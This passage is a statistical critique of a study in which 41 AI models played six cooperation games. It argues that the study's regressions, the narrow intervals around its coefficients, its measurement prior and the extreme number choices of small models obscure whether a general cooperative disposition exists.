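Kumar and colleagues tested the largest sample of AI models in several cooperation games, but did not run a factor analysis. Their April 2026 version covered 35 models, and a later version covers 41 models from 12 families. Fifteen of the 41 come from Alibaba. If differences between companies accounted for half of the variance in every game, the 41 models would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

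Each model played the standard version of six games 50 times per game, with ten players in two groups of five. Teams of agents running on the same models then analyzed data sets and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. The next table shows the main score in each game, two reference points for it, and the sign of its relation to the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports.

| Game | Score | Selfish or safest choice | Best for everyone | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
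|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort | 0 | 10 | + | − | − |
| Common pool | Extraction | 10 | 0 | − | + | unclear |
| Common pool with sanctions | Extraction | 10 | 0 | + | − | + |
| Collective risk | Contribution per round | 0 | 1.25 | + | + | − |
| O-Ring production | Withdrawal | 0 | 6 | − | − | − |
| Public goods | Contribution to own group | 0 | 10 | − | + | − |

The mixed signs are weaker evidence against a single cooperative disposition than they seem. If such a disposition helped teams, we might expect higher scores in every game to predict better reports, once the extraction scores were reversed. But each coefficient describes one game with the other five held constant, and strongly correlated predictors often get opposite signs. For example, if two games correlate at 0.9 and their scores correlate with report quality at 0.3 and 0.1, their standardized coefficients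 are 1.11 and −0.89. The two common-pool games show this pattern for quality, with coefficients of 0.65 and −0.52. These shrank to 0.42 and −0.26 in a robustness check that estimated the game scores separately from the reports.

The intervals around the coefficients are also too narrow. The regression has 3,473 rows, one for each combination of AI model and test condition, but a model's game scores are the same in all its rows, so there are only 41 different score profiles. The regression has no term for anything else a model's rows share. With about 85 rows per model, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in the residuals would roughly triple the standard errors. The interval for the negative relation between O-Ring withdrawals and completeness would then still exclude zero, but the interval for the positive relation between weakest-link effort and accuracy would not.

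Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret. Players withdraw units from a shared pool to raise the quality of their own work, and a team produces nothing if any member withdraws nothing. Withdrawing more is therefore the cooperative choice up to 6 units, yet Kumar and colleagues interpret high withdrawals as disengagement from the team. A higher score does not always mean more cooperation, because 2 and 10 are both far from the best choice of 6. The collective risk score has the same problem, because everyone does best by contributing 1.25 tokens per round. A factor analysis would have to replace such scores with their distance from the best choice.

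### A measurement model that could include a factor

The statistical method in this study is more careful about measurement error than the other two. If $\bar y_{ij}$ is the average score of AI model $i$ in game $j$ over many simulations, the model treats it as a noisy measurement of a true disposition $\theta_{ij}$:

$$\bar y_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(\theta_{ij}, \mathrm{SE}_{ij}^2), \qquad \theta_{ij} = \mu_j + \sigma_j z_{ij}$$

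It then pulls imprecise scores toward the average for their game. The largest standard error was 0.25 standard deviations, so no score moves more than about 6 per cent of the way to the average.

The prior gives each $z_{ij}$ its own independent standard normal distribution. This assumes that a model's disposition in one game says nothing about its disposition in another, which is the opposite of a general cooperative factor. Changing one line would let the data decide:

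$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\; e_{ij}$$

If all the loadings $\lambda_j$ came out near zero, the original version would be adequate.

A separate regression by Kumar and colleagues tends toward the opposite conclusion. It predicts how far play was from the best outcome for everyone, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is selfish play. Each AI model gets one intercept that applies to all six games, which works like a general factor with equal loadings. The standard deviation between model families was 0.084, and only the Gemma 4 family clearly differed from the average, playing 0.14 closer to the best outcome. Differences between games were far larger, and play in the weakest-link game was 0.52 closer to the best outcome than play in the collective-risk game. If each game supplied the same number of simulations, differences between games would account for over a third of the total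 variance, while model size, family, individual model and prompt together would account for only about a tenth. The rest mixes chance with behavior that a model shows in only one game, so the correlations between games can't be worked out from these figures.

### Extreme choices as a false factor

Kumar and colleagues also describe a pattern that could mislead a factor analysis. Several small AI models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers close to the maximum of 10 in three quite different games. They extracted 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, which is selfish, but chose effort levels of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, which is cooperative. In the collective-risk game, they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, about seven times their fair share. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B varied their choices more with each game's rules.

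A few such models can create a strong factor. Suppose that 25 of 30 AI models have unrelated scores across games, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other five always choose 10. The difference between the two groups adds (1/6)(5/6) × 25 = 3.47 to the variance of each game, and variation within the groups adds (5/6) × 4 = 3.33, so every pair of games correlates at 3.47/6.80 = 0.51. If choosing a high number is generous in every game, a factor analysis will produce what looks like a general cooperative factor, with loadings of about 0.71, although it reflects only a preference for large numbers.

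Games in which a high number is selfish reveal the problem. After the researcher reverses their scores, models that always choose 10 look selfish in those games and generous in the others, so the two groups of games have loadings with opposite signs. Two of the six games are of this kind, both common-pool games. A better design would split the games evenly between the two directions, as psychologists do with questionnaires to detect people who agree with every statement.

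The paper reports no correlations among the six games, but its code and data are public, so other researchers can calculate them. With 41 independent AI models, an average correlation of about 0.2 would give a parallel analysis a better-than-even chance of detecting a common factor. Because the models are related, the correlation would need to be higher. A reanalysis should also account for the similarity between the two common-pool games, which differ only in that one adds a round of penalties, and check whether any factor remains when the small models that choose the maximum are excluded.
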